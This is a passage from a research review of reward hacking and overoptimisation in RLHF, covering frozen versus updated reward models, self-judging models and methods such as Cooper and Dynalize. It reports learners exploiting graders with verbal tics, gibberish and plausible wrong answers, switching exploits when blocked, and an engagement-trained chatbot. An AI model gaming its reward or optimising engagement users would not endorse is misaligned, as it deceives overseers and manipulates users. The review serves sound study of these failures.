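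This result fits poorly with the prediction that every round would add as much as the first, which assumes that the learner continues from where it stopped, the setup that failed. By the same reasoning, gains add up if each round ends near its peak, but losses add up if each round runs far past it. Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps per round and accordingly recommend stopping early when the learner will continue from its previous state.

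They attribute the failure to recover partly to a loss of variety in the learner's replies. The example with three replies shows why that matters. Suppose the learner has one adjustable number for each reply, and someone corrects the score of the polished but wrong Reply 3 from 9 to 2. Under the basic update rule, the average push towards the good reply is its share of the learner's replies times its lead over the average reward:

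- from the original shares: 0.49 × (7 − 5.45) ≈ 0.76
- from the over-optimised shares at β = 0.25: 0.016 × (7 − 2.08) ≈ 0.08

The good reply has a bigger lead in the second case, but the learner gives it so rarely that the push towards it is only about a tenth as strong. If the learner gave it only 0.01 percent of the time, the push would be about 0.0005. The optimum is still to give the good reply nearly every time, even if the penalty now measures distance from the over-optimised learner. However, training may not reach that optimum in the steps available.

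A habit from an early frozen period can outlast the reward that produced it. A later correction is much less useful if the learner has almost stopped trying anything else, which is a reason to keep rounds short even when the labels are perfect. But such a habit is weak evidence of a lasting value, because a learner that hardly ever produces an alternative can get the same low gold score as one whose behaviour promotes some unwanted goal across many situations. Wolf and colleagues report the scores of these runs but don't describe the replies, so the learner may have kept its old exploit or found a new one in each reward model. Comparing replies across rounds would distinguish the two. Adding some of the base model's replies to the training data would test the role of variety. If the learner then recovered quickly, the habit was probably never deeply ingrained.

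Restarting from the base model means the learner has nothing to unlearn, but it also makes every round resemble the relearning tests that new learners failed in some of the Atari games. The language models had the advantage of starting from a competent base model instead of random play. With pooled labels, their reward models were also trained on replies from every stage between the base model and the latest learner. McKinney and colleagues suspected that this kind of coverage was missing in HalfCheetah.

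### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

A 410-million-parameter learner is small, and no people took part in the AlpacaFarm rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger case, in which Meta trained fifteen versions of a 70-billion-parameter model to play characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta pooled its preference data and started each version from the same Llama 3.1 checkpoint, the two choices that had worked best on AlpacaFarm. The main reward came from a model of annotators' preferences for engaging replies. From August 2024, Meta tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week.

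The table shows how quickly a frozen reward model went out of date. It gives the accuracy of four of the reward models at predicting annotators' choices in prerecorded conversations, where guessing would score 50 percent.

| Reward model's latest labels (2024) | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
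| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model lost most of its advantage over guessing within a month. Retraining restored accuracy on new batches without reducing it much on old ones. The decline can't all be attributed to changes in the learner, since the users' conversations and the product were changing too.

Retraining didn't prevent overoptimisation within a round. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so in only 43.7 percent. Version 12 barely changed how often real users engaged with the chatbots, and the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent. The version also used far more emojis. The team changed its annotation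 guidelines and data, and began to treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning. Version 14 then raised the two engagement measures by 8.8 and 11.2 percent, respectively.

Version 13 started from the Llama checkpoint, so it didn't have to unlearn version 12's habits, which may be why the recovery was so quick. Nobody tested this by continuing from version 12. The model and its reward model were both updated, and the reward model received real information from annotators and users. But that information was about engagement, and the tests measured engagement in the product the model was trained for. A chatbot can hold people's attention for reasons they would not endorse, and more engagement data would only make it better at doing so.

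### A judge that is always right

The gold model makes the AlpacaFarm results easier to interpret but more favourable to retraining. Its choices define the true reward, so every new label is correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the gap between what annotators choose and what people want. A reply that only looks right, like the robot hand's false grasp, can win a human comparison in every round.

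*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) notes that users' preferences may also drift towards the habits a model already has, whereas a frozen gold model applies the same standard throughout. If annotators drift, their growing agreement with the reward model would be a sign of coadaptation, not improvement. This needn't lead to a runaway loop, and in one of the paper's tests of repeated fine-tuning, a model's traits rarely grew stronger. But retraining isn't guaranteed to fix a reward model. One attempt to fix a reward model for counselling failed, and *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) deals with retraining loops that do harm.

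Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for a learner capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. They considered their own models too weak to do this, and the learner on AlpacaFarm was even smaller.

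## Reward signals corrected while the learner trains

On AlpacaFarm, each reward model stayed frozen long enough that the learner could overoptimise against it. Newer systems correct the reward within a single run, sometimes at every step. Cooper does this by updating the reward model alongside the learner. Dynalize leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its scores.

### Checked answers for a changing reward model

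In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on mathematics problems with known answers. A program can grade the replies to such problems by extracting each final answer and comparing it with the reference answer by fixed rules, but it may reject a correct answer because of its format. On a benchmark of 549 correct and 549 wrong replies, the program Math-Verify accepted only 345 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones. A reply it accepted was therefore correct 96 percent of the time, while a reply it rejected could well be correct too.

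The alternative is a reward model that reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and estimates the probability that the reply is correct. It copes better with unusual formats, but a learner may find wrong answers that it scores highly. In Cooper, the reward model grades the learner, and the program supplies examples for correcting the reward model. Each training step goes as follows:

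1. The learner writes 16 replies to each question. The reward model scores them, and the learner trains on how each score compares with the others for that question.
2. Cooper picks one of the replies that the program accepts, at random, as the good example.
3. A second language model rewrites this reply so that it reaches a wrong answer. If the program doesn't confirm that the new answer is wrong, the model tries again.
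4. The reward model trains to score the good example above the bad one, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

Pairing one good example with one bad one also avoids a problem that *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes. Replies collected during training are often unbalanced, because the learner gets nearly every attempt at an easy question right. The paper gives the rarer outcome more weight. If the learner answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time, each correct reply gets a weight of 0.1 and each wrong one 0.9, so the two groups count equally.

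Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with a run that used a frozen copy of the same reward model. The learner, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 problems. With the frozen reward model, the learner did well at first, but around step 120 its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 58 percent to below 52 percent. At the same time, its training reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum. With Cooper, the training reward stayed around 0.5, and the learner ended at 58.05 percent on MATH500.

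The researchers' explanation is that the reward model adapts as the learner changes and closes exploits before they accumulate. But the reward model never trains on the learner's own wrong answers, because every bad example is made by rewriting a good one. The two replies in a pair probably share most of their style and working, and differ mainly in whether the answer is right. Training on such pairs may teach the reward model to ignore whatever the two have in common, including any mannerism the learner has started to overuse. That would protect against exploits in general, without the reward model having to recognise a particular one. The researchers could test whether the pairs have to be current by building the same number from the initial learner's replies.

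In Cooper, the learner and its trainer both update. At every step, a program compares the learner's latest replies with reference answers, which provides new information about the goal. The tests were all mathematics problems, so they measured how well the learner's skill carried over to similar work, not its goals.

### A frozen judge that worked

Reward hacking isn't a fundamental problem with frozen trainers in general. Hong and colleagues call it "a fundamental problem with static reward models", and that may be true of reward models like theirs. But in a third run, the learner trained directly on Math-Verify's verdicts and improved steadily, even though the rules never changed.

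| Trainer | Changes during the run? | MATH500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 54.63% | 54.93% |
| Frozen reward model | No | 29.70% | 29.17% |
| Frozen rules | No | 57.55% | 57.48% |
| Cooper | Yes | 58.05% | 58.02% |

The averages cover five sets of mathematics problems. The paper reports an average of 38.91 percent with the frozen reward model, but the five scores average 29.17 percent. The final MATH500 score with the frozen model is far below 52 percent, so the learner presumably kept getting worse after the initial fall.

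Cooper beat the frozen rules by only about half a point. The paper gives a single score for each setting, so a gap this small could be chance. The 28-point gap on MATH500 between the two frozen trainers is much less likely to be chance. It has to come from the errors each trainer makes, since both were frozen.

Oddly, the reward model was more accurate than the rules, judging 89.4 percent of the benchmark replies correctly compared with 79.9 percent. But the rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers, which deprives the learner of a reward it deserved but gives it nothing new to pursue. Accepting a wrong answer is much more dangerous, because the learner can produce that kind of answer more and more often.

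The reward model's benchmark accuracy stayed around 89.7 percent throughout the Cooper run, even as the model was updated. The learner's performance collapsed with the frozen reward model and improved steadily with the updated one, although the two had almost the same measured accuracy.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast among frozen judges in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter learner on mathematics. Fixed rules graded each answer, a model rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected, and GPT-4o provided an independent check on the rewards. Fine-tuning the rechecking model improved its accuracy on recorded answers. But after about 450 iterations, the learner began to exploit this model, which accepted a single bracket or gibberish as a correct answer, and the learner's real performance collapsed. Another frozen judge, xVerify,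 gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the learner kept improving.

A learner can exploit a judge's errors only if it produces answers that the judge wrongly accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a learner initially produced each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs, and in all 12 the learner first exploited the answer with the highest product. The acceptance rate alone would have predicted only six of the 12. The researchers had to plant the worthless answers in the learner's earlier training, because a learner this small almost never produced them unprompted. No learner exploited the judge xVerify. When the researchers blocked the first answer a learner had exploited, the learner exploited another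 instead, 10 or 20 steps later than before.

Fixed rules also go out of date. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that the rules rejected more correct answers as the models writing the answers became stronger. On one harder dataset, the rules recognised only 78 percent of a strong model's correct answers. Having a frozen, general-purpose model recheck the rejected answers raised the learner's average test score from 55.0 to 57.3. This recheck needs a reference answer, which a short story or a conversation with a patient doesn't have.

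### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) worked on those same two tasks in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Their method, Dynalize, keeps a frozen reward model as the main measure of quality and adds a proposer, a penalty buffer and a judge.

Every five training steps, the proposer, a large language model called GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the learner's latest replies, two for each of 16 prompts. It also receives each reply's score from the reward model and whether that score is above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for bad habits in the above-average replies, since the reward model already discourages the below-average ones. When it finds a habit in replies to at least two prompts, it writes a short description that a judge can apply to a single reply.

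The penalty buffer is the list of descriptions currently in force. It gains at most one entry per proposal, after a further check for overlap with the existing ones, and loses an entry when no sampled reply triggers it. The judge, a smaller language model, compares every reply with the whole list. The learner then trains on

reward = r(reply) − λ × (number of penalties that the reply triggers)

where r is the reward model's score and λ is 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a half-point lead means a 62 percent chance of being preferred. A reply with one penalised habit therefore breaks even with a clean reply only if the reward model prefers it at least that strongly. With four such habits the reply needs a two-point lead. The penalties make a habit more expensive without banning it.

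In the counselling task, the learner wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient. The prompts came from 10,000 samples of real, anonymised conversations, and the reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. In the creative writing task, the learner wrote short stories for 12,414 prompts, and the reward model was trained on people's choices between stories. The learner in both tasks was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, trained for 200 steps with 512 replies per step.

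Baldo and colleagues used outside benchmarks to estimate the true reward. MindEval simulates whole counselling conversations and scores them from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100.

| | Counselling, reward model only | Counselling, Dynalize | Writing, reward model only | Writing, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
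| Average benchmark score, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark score at step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Average reward model score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the learners ended with higher scores from the reward model and lower scores on the benchmarks. Stopping early would have avoided the decline, but the penalties did more than delay it. Even the best checkpoints without penalties scored below the late averages with Dynalize.

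GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. The researchers therefore had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Dynalize still scored higher late in training, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 when GLM 5.2 was the judge. The researchers don't describe a similar check for the stories.

### "Okay" and "galactic"

The habits were often harmless in a single reply. When the counselling learner trained on the reward model alone, the share of its replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. In creative writing, the learner settled on one theme whatever the prompt, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic".

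Other habits damaged conversations more. One patient said they still talked to an old friend occasionally, but the two of them were different people now. The learner trained without penalties opened with "Okay", described the patient's feelings back to them at length, brought up their mood, anxiety, daughter and new home, and then asked what kind of connection would suit them. The learner trained with Dynalize acknowledged that the friendship had changed and asked what was most missing from it.

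During training, the proposer wrote 20 penalties for counselling, including ones for asking several questions at once, offering a menu of options and explaining the science behind an unrequested breathing exercise. Without penalties, over 90 percent of the final replies to new prompts triggered at least one of the 20, and replies triggered more than four on average. With Dynalize, the average was below two. The biggest difference on MindEval was in the rating for natural, unformulaic language, which was 2.52 without penalties and 3.66 with them.

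Some habits also appeared in the learner's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In creative writing without penalties, the share of reasoning traces that named the source of the prompts, an online forum for story ideas, grew from 1 percent to 59 percent. The learner may have begun to infer whose taste it was being graded on, or it may have been repeating a phrase out of habit.

Baldo and colleagues tested whether longer conversations alone would solve the problem, since a reward model given only one reply at a time can't detect that the previous five also began with "Okay". The learner wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model was given the conversation so far. Without penalties, the benchmark score still rose and then fell, and the proposer found some of the same habits.

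In these runs, the learner and the list of penalties changed while the reward model stayed frozen. The new information came from GLM 5.2's assessments of the learner's current replies, with no new judgements from psychologists or readers. The final reward therefore reflects GLM 5.2's preferences as well as the psychologists'. The benchmarks covered new prompts and simulated patients, but the same two kinds of task.

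In creative writing, a penalty for excessive length entered the buffer at step 25 and again at step 45. A penalty leaves the buffer only when no sampled reply triggers it, so the learner had apparently stopped writing overlong stories and then started again. The frozen reward model presumably still favoured long stories, so removing the penalty meant they were rewarded again. This is a single case, but it looks more like the learner was responding to the current reward than that it had come to value brevity.

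### Repairing the reward model and starting again

By the end of a counselling run, Dynalize has produced a list of the reward model's weaknesses and thousands of replies that illustrate them. Baldo and colleagues used these to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs of replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model, while the other triggered at least one penalty. The researchers added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so training examples, trained a new reward model, and froze it for a new run.

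The repair failed. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. Accuracy on the reward model's test set was almost the same for the original reward model (78.48 percent) and the repaired one (78.61 percent), so it was not useful for predicting the failure or measuring progress.

When the researchers ran Dynalize with the repaired reward model, the proposer wrote 15 penalties, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first set. One was for replies that were too short, such as a one-word "Night." to end a conversation. Many of the original penalties had targeted long-winded replies, so the repair may have overcorrected. But the new list also has a penalty called "Stacked multi-part questions", the same name as one on the first list, and another for restating the patient's words before asking a question. The 15,000 pairs apparently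 hadn't removed even the habits they targeted.

This resembles the Atari experiments, in which new learners exploited reward models that had already trained on labels from a full run. It also fits Lyu, Zhao and Qin's finding that a learner switches to another exploit when one is blocked. A list of past exploits covers only what one learner did under one reward model, and changing the reward model changes which habits earn reward.

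The experiment doesn't show that the penalties have to keep changing. To test that, Baldo and colleagues would have to train a new learner with the same judge and the finished list of 20 penalties, fixed from the start. If the new learner did as well as the one trained with Dynalize, adapting would have helped only by discovering the list. The repair test replaced explicit penalties with extra training data, which discourages the same habits less directly.

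### Habits too rare to notice

Dynalize acts only after a habit has appeared. With Dynalize, "Okay" openings at first spread just as they did without it. They declined once a penalty for filler openings, with "Okay, so" among its examples, entered the buffer at step 47, almost a quarter of the way through the run.

The proposer also reads only a sixteenth of the replies from a step. If a habit appears in 10 percent of replies, independently of the prompt, the chance that it turns up for at least two of the 16 sampled prompts is about 84 percent. For a habit in 1 percent of replies, the chance is about 4 percent, and the proposer might still not recognise it. With a proposal every five steps, there are 40 chances to catch a rare habit over the run, but the habit may have been rewarded hundreds of times before it is caught.

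That is tolerable for a verbal tic, which does harm mostly through repetition, but not for a counselling chatbot that gives dangerous advice in one reply out of a hundred. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent a habit before it appears, and suggest looking for early traces of it in the model's internal representations.

### Updates without new labels

A reward model can also change during training without new judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it on the old comparisons, but gives more weight to replies that the current learner is likely to write. This improved results in summarisation and chat. In the example with three replies, a comparison between the polished but wrong Reply 3 and the good reply would count about 50 times as much once the learner reached the β = 0.5 optimum. Even a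 few correct labels for Reply 3 in the old data would then strongly influence the reward model, but reweighting cannot help if there are none.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, found that the internal states of a language model's deeper layers tend to be more alike for two replies with the same human preference label than for two with different labels. Their method, R2M, therefore gives the reward model the learner's internal states as well as the text of each reply. After each update to the learner, R2M pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt, treats the first as better, and trains a small part of the reward model on these pairs.

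Although R2M's reward model trains on its own rankings, it produced a better learner than a frozen reward model did. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 learner, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, was 28.4 percent with a frozen reward model and 34.5 percent with R2M. Updating the reward model on pairs it had ranked itself, but without the internal states, gave 31.0 percent. Replacing the states with random noise gave 25.4 percent, so the states evidently carried useful information. The reward model's accuracy on recorded human preferences also rose, from 72.3 to 78.6 percent.

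But the updates contain no outside judgement of the learner's new replies. In the three-reply example, R2M would label Reply 3 the winner and train the reward model to prefer it more strongly, unless the learner's internal states already represented that the reply was bad. Cooper can correct such an error because its program compares the answer with a reference, and Dynalize can because a different model reads the reply. R2M's training also reinforces whatever internal states accompany high scores, which could gradually make those states less reliable as evidence of quality. To check for this coadaptation, the researchers could have people label the learner's highest-scoring replies late in training and see whether the reward model is still accurate on them.

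## Live AI feedback and models that judge themselves

R2M's reward model learned from its own rankings of the learner's replies. In other methods, the learner does all the judging. Researchers often call this online RLAIF, but they also use that name when a separate, fixed AI judge labels the learner's newest replies. A judge that is also the learner, or that trains alongside it, can lose its faults or pick up new ones, while a fixed judge can't.

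### A fixed judge for the newest replies

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, tested a fixed judge on three tasks: summarising online posts, giving helpful replies and avoiding harmful ones. Their training repeats three steps:

1. The learner writes two replies to the same prompt.
2. A larger language model compares them, once in each order so that position doesn't sway the result, and picks the better one.
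3. The learner trains directly on that choice, which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

The learner was the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was the large version. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the learner on an existing set of human choices between replies it hadn't generated. On summaries, this copy's win rate over its starting point fell sharply at around step 3,500, while the learner trained on live labels kept improving. Human raters then compared the best version of each, so the late decline didn't lower the copy's result.

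| Task | Live AI labels won | Tie | Old human labels won | Quality out of 5, live vs old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 vs 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 vs 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 vs 3.57 |

Timing may not fully explain these large margins, because a strong AI judge supplied the live labels and people supplied the old ones. The judge's strength mattered a lot. When Guo and colleagues used a judge the same size as the learner, the learner with live labels won only 36 percent of comparisons with the one trained on old human labels, compared with 82 percent when they used the large judge. Another AI model, Gemini Pro, made these comparisons. Human raters scored the small-judge learner and the old-label learner about the same, at 3.41 and 3.46.

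In another test, both learners received live scores, one from the large judge and the other from a frozen reward model trained on that judge's labels. The learner scored by the reward model won fewer than 30 percent of comparisons with the other. The reward model may have gone out of date as the learner's replies changed, or it may have been a poor copy of the judge from the start. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports a similar but smaller gap. Annotators preferred the trained learner's summaries to the starting model's 74 percent of the time when the AI judge scored replies directly, and 68 percent when a reward model scored them instead. The form of the verdict also matters. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Advantage Regression* that an AI judge's numerical scores agreed with people more often than its choices between pairs did.

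Guo and colleagues updated only the learner. The new information was the judge's verdicts on the learner's current replies, and they tested the learner on the kinds of prompts it had trained on.

A learner can still exploit a fixed judge that labels its newest replies. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), learners trained on small fixed judges, and a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored them as a check. All the learners eventually earned very high rewards from their own judges. Those whose judges gave verdicts without reasoning ended up with very low scores from the larger model. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were harder to exploit, but their learners also got worse as training went on.

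### A model that scores its own replies

A fixed judge can't improve as the learner does. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) saw this as a limit on training and tried to remove it by using Llama 2 70B, an early open model from Meta, as both learner and judge.

The researchers first trained the model on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of judging. A model had written the judging examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked replies in the same order as people did. The resulting Model 1 wrote four replies to each new prompt and scored each reply three times, from 0 to 5, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one and trained on these pairs to get Model 2. They then used Model 2's scores of its own replies to train Model 3.

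| | Without judging examples | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human choices between replies | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Replies scored 5 that people also ranked best | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

The answers clearly improved. Judging improved too, but most of the gain came from the human-filtered examples, before any self-judging. The two rounds of self-training raised agreement by only three points on a test set of 541 examples, which could be chance.

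Some of the improvement in answers may have come from length, since replies more than doubled in length between Model 1 and Model 3 and GPT-4 did most of the grading. The researchers also preferred the later models in blind comparisons on 50 prompts. Gains in mathematics were small, and the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes earlier self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics.

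The learner and judge both changed, and no person supplied new labels after the initial examples. But the researchers decided when to stop each round by having an outside judge, Claude 2, compare successive versions of the model on validation prompts. They didn't try keeping Model 1 as the judge for the final round, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing the judge helped.

### The same self-judge, frozen and changing

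Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, made that comparison by training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for three rounds on safety prompts. In one version, the current learner labelled its own replies as safe or unsafe. In the other, a frozen copy of the starting model labelled them. GPT-5 independently estimated the true reward.

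Under normal conditions, the share of safe replies rose from 89.9 percent to 92.2 percent with the changing judge and to 91.5 percent with the frozen one. Each result comes from a single run, so the 0.7-point difference may be due to chance.

The researchers then flipped some of the correct labels in the first round, in the same way for both versions, and did not flip any in later rounds. The table shows how much the proportion of safe replies changed after that shared first round.

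| Correct labels in the first round | Change with a changing judge | Change with a frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 points | between −0.1 and 0 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 points | between −0.1 and 0 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 points | −0.1 points |
| 67.8% | −9.2 points | −0.4 points |
| 17.0% | −48.8 points | −6.0 points |

With the frozen judge, most of the damage stopped after the first round. The changing judge shares all its parameters with the learner, so the bad labels damaged both, and the damaged judge then labeled the next round.

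Even without sabotage, the share of safe replies from a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, fell from 88.6 to 45.4 percent after three rounds of self-judging. At the start, its verdicts matched GPT-5's only 71.8 percent of the time, compared with 84.8 percent for the larger Llama. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved, but by less each round, with its share of safe replies rising from 86.6 percent to 88.8, 89.8 and then 90.1.

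Over the undisturbed run, the larger Llama's agreement with GPT-5 rose to 91.1 percent. A judge that approved everything would have scored slightly higher, because 92.2 percent of the model's replies were safe by then. In the collapsed run, agreement and the share of safe replies were also nearly equal, at 44.4 and 45.4 percent. A judge that increasingly approved whatever the learner wrote would produce both results, so agreement on current replies is a poor measure of whether a self-judge can still tell good replies from bad ones.

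Yuan and colleagues suggested that a model gets better at judging because it gets better at following instructions in general. Zhu and colleagues' analysis gives this idea only weak support. In an undisturbed run, they examined the parts of each update most likely to alter the model's verdicts. Measured by squared size, about 45 percent of this change would have moved the verdicts closer to GPT-5's, and about 40 percent would have moved them further away. When they chose prompts that the model judged badly, 76 percent of the change would have moved the verdicts further away.

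### How a shared preference grows

Zhu and colleagues list known biases of AI judges, including self-preference (favouring their own output) and favouring replies that are long or in a certain position. When the judge is also the learner, self-preference means the labels reward whatever it already tends to write, and training makes it write more of that.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) models an extreme form of self-reward, in which a reply's score is the logarithm of its probability under the current learner. In the example with three replies, using this score with a β of 1 would square each reply's share in every round, then rescale the shares to total 100 percent. After one round, the mediocre reply rises from 50 to 51 percent, the good reply stays at about 49 percent, and the polished but wrong reply falls from 1 to 0.02 percent. After eight rounds, the mediocre reply has 99.4 percent,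 and the average true quality has fallen from 5.45 to about 4.0.

The mediocre reply wins only because it started one percentage point ahead. If the good reply had started ahead, it would have won instead, which is why self-reward can make a learner that is usually right even more reliable. The process also eliminates the polished but wrong reply, but only because that reply was rare. It would eliminate an equally rare excellent reply just as fast. A real AI judge follows written instructions instead of scoring replies by their probability, so its bias towards familiar replies should be weaker than it is here.

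### More convincing wrong answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts about GSM8K answers. The judge never saw the correct answers, which Zhou kept for checking. The main learner, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had to answer without reasoning, so it was right only about 21 percent of the time. After two rounds, the judge approved 94 percent of the learner's answers, up from 72 percent, but only 20 percent were correct.

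The judge hadn't simply become more lenient. A frozen copy of the starting model also accepted many more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones. Zhou then showed the wrong answers to judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the learner's own model | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
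| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |

Self-preference is probably not the whole explanation, because Gemma, which is from another family, accepted even more of these answers than the learner's own model did. But acceptance rose by 20 to 26 points among the Qwen judges, compared with 9 for Llama and 15 for Gemma, which had less room to rise. The learner seems to have found errors that look plausible to most models, and especially to those in its own family. A better test of self-preference would have several models judge one another's answers, matched for quality.

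The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the learner's error rate, so the high error rate in Zhou's main setting allowed an unusually large gap. When the learners reasoned step by step and started at 76 to 88 percent accuracy, the gap was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

### Separate judges and independent answers

Guo and colleagues' results support using a separate model as the judge if it is also stronger than the learner. Simply using a different model, or several, helped much less in Zhou's experiment. When a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all had to approve an answer, they still passed 55 percent of the wrong answers, up from 44 percent before self-training. Training the learner against all three didn't solve the problem either.

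A stronger judge costs more to run, so some developers use it sparingly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 is both the learner and the regular judge, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 writes feedback to guide Haiku's judgments.

Zhou had much more success by changing what the judge did before giving its verdict. A judge instructed to rework the problem while checking an answer still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. When the same judge had to commit to its own answer first, the figure fell to 1.2 percent, even though it could still see the learner's answer. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate, about 7 percent here. The judge continued to reject wrong answers when Zhou used this procedure to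 supply the training reward. The procedure worked without reference answers, but it requires a task in which two answers either match or don't, so it can't be used for writing short stories.

### Critics tied to checkable tasks

If correct answers are available, the developers can reward the learner for matching them. In Zhou's control run, this raised accuracy by about three points and left the judge's approval rate almost unchanged. Zhu and colleagues got a similar benefit by correcting some of the self-judge's wrong labels. The share of safe replies was 95.6 percent with the corrections and 92.2 percent without them. Cooper also relies on correct answers or labels.

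Checks of this kind can also train a critic, a model that both judges a reply and writes comments on it. Comments can't be checked against a correct answer, but developers can test what happens when the learner follows them. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that learns both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The model revises a solution several times using the same critique, and the critique earns more reward when more of the revisions are correct. Adding this reward improved both the model's answers and its critiques on MATH500.

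*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) applies the idea to web pages. The critic reads a page's requirements and code and predicts which requirements the page fails. During training, a browser runs the page to check these predictions. Once the critic can tell working features from broken ones, it also earns reward when its advice leads to a better page. Praising broken code would earn the critic no reward, because the browser check would show that the features don't work.

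Some systems combine a correctness check with the learner's own judgments. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for models that reason about sound, the learner compares its own lines of reasoning. Each line's reward is its checked result plus the share of comparisons it wins, with equal weight on both. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a wrong answer that wins every comparison earns the same total reward as a correct answer that loses every one. With a smaller weight, the comparisons could still separate equally correct answers, but a correct answer would always earn more than a wrong one.

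When nothing can be checked, the critic's reward has to come from another opinion. One of the rewards in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) is 1 if an AI judge rates the revised reply better than the original, 0.5 if it rates them about equal, and 0 if it rates the revision worse. If the judge and the learner are both biased toward padded prose, a critic that recommends padding gets a reward of 1.

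### Written criteria

Developers can give an AI judge written principles for any task, and learners respond to them. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer replies that were "helpful and very short", the average length of the learner's replies fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and human quality ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.26. The wording can also strongly affect the judge's decisions. Yuan and colleagues tried two five-point scales with the same model, and its agreement with people was 65.1 percent with one and 26.6 percent with the other.

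Even when written criteria stay the same, the standard can change, because the judge still has to interpret them. Zhu and colleagues' self-judges used written safety criteria throughout, and Llama 3.2 3B still collapsed.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge frozen and changed the criteria instead. The method relies on choosing a good story being easier than writing one. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model picked the best of several stories it had written, GPT-5.2 chose that story over a single attempt more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. A model's choices can therefore provide a training signal even before its writing improves.

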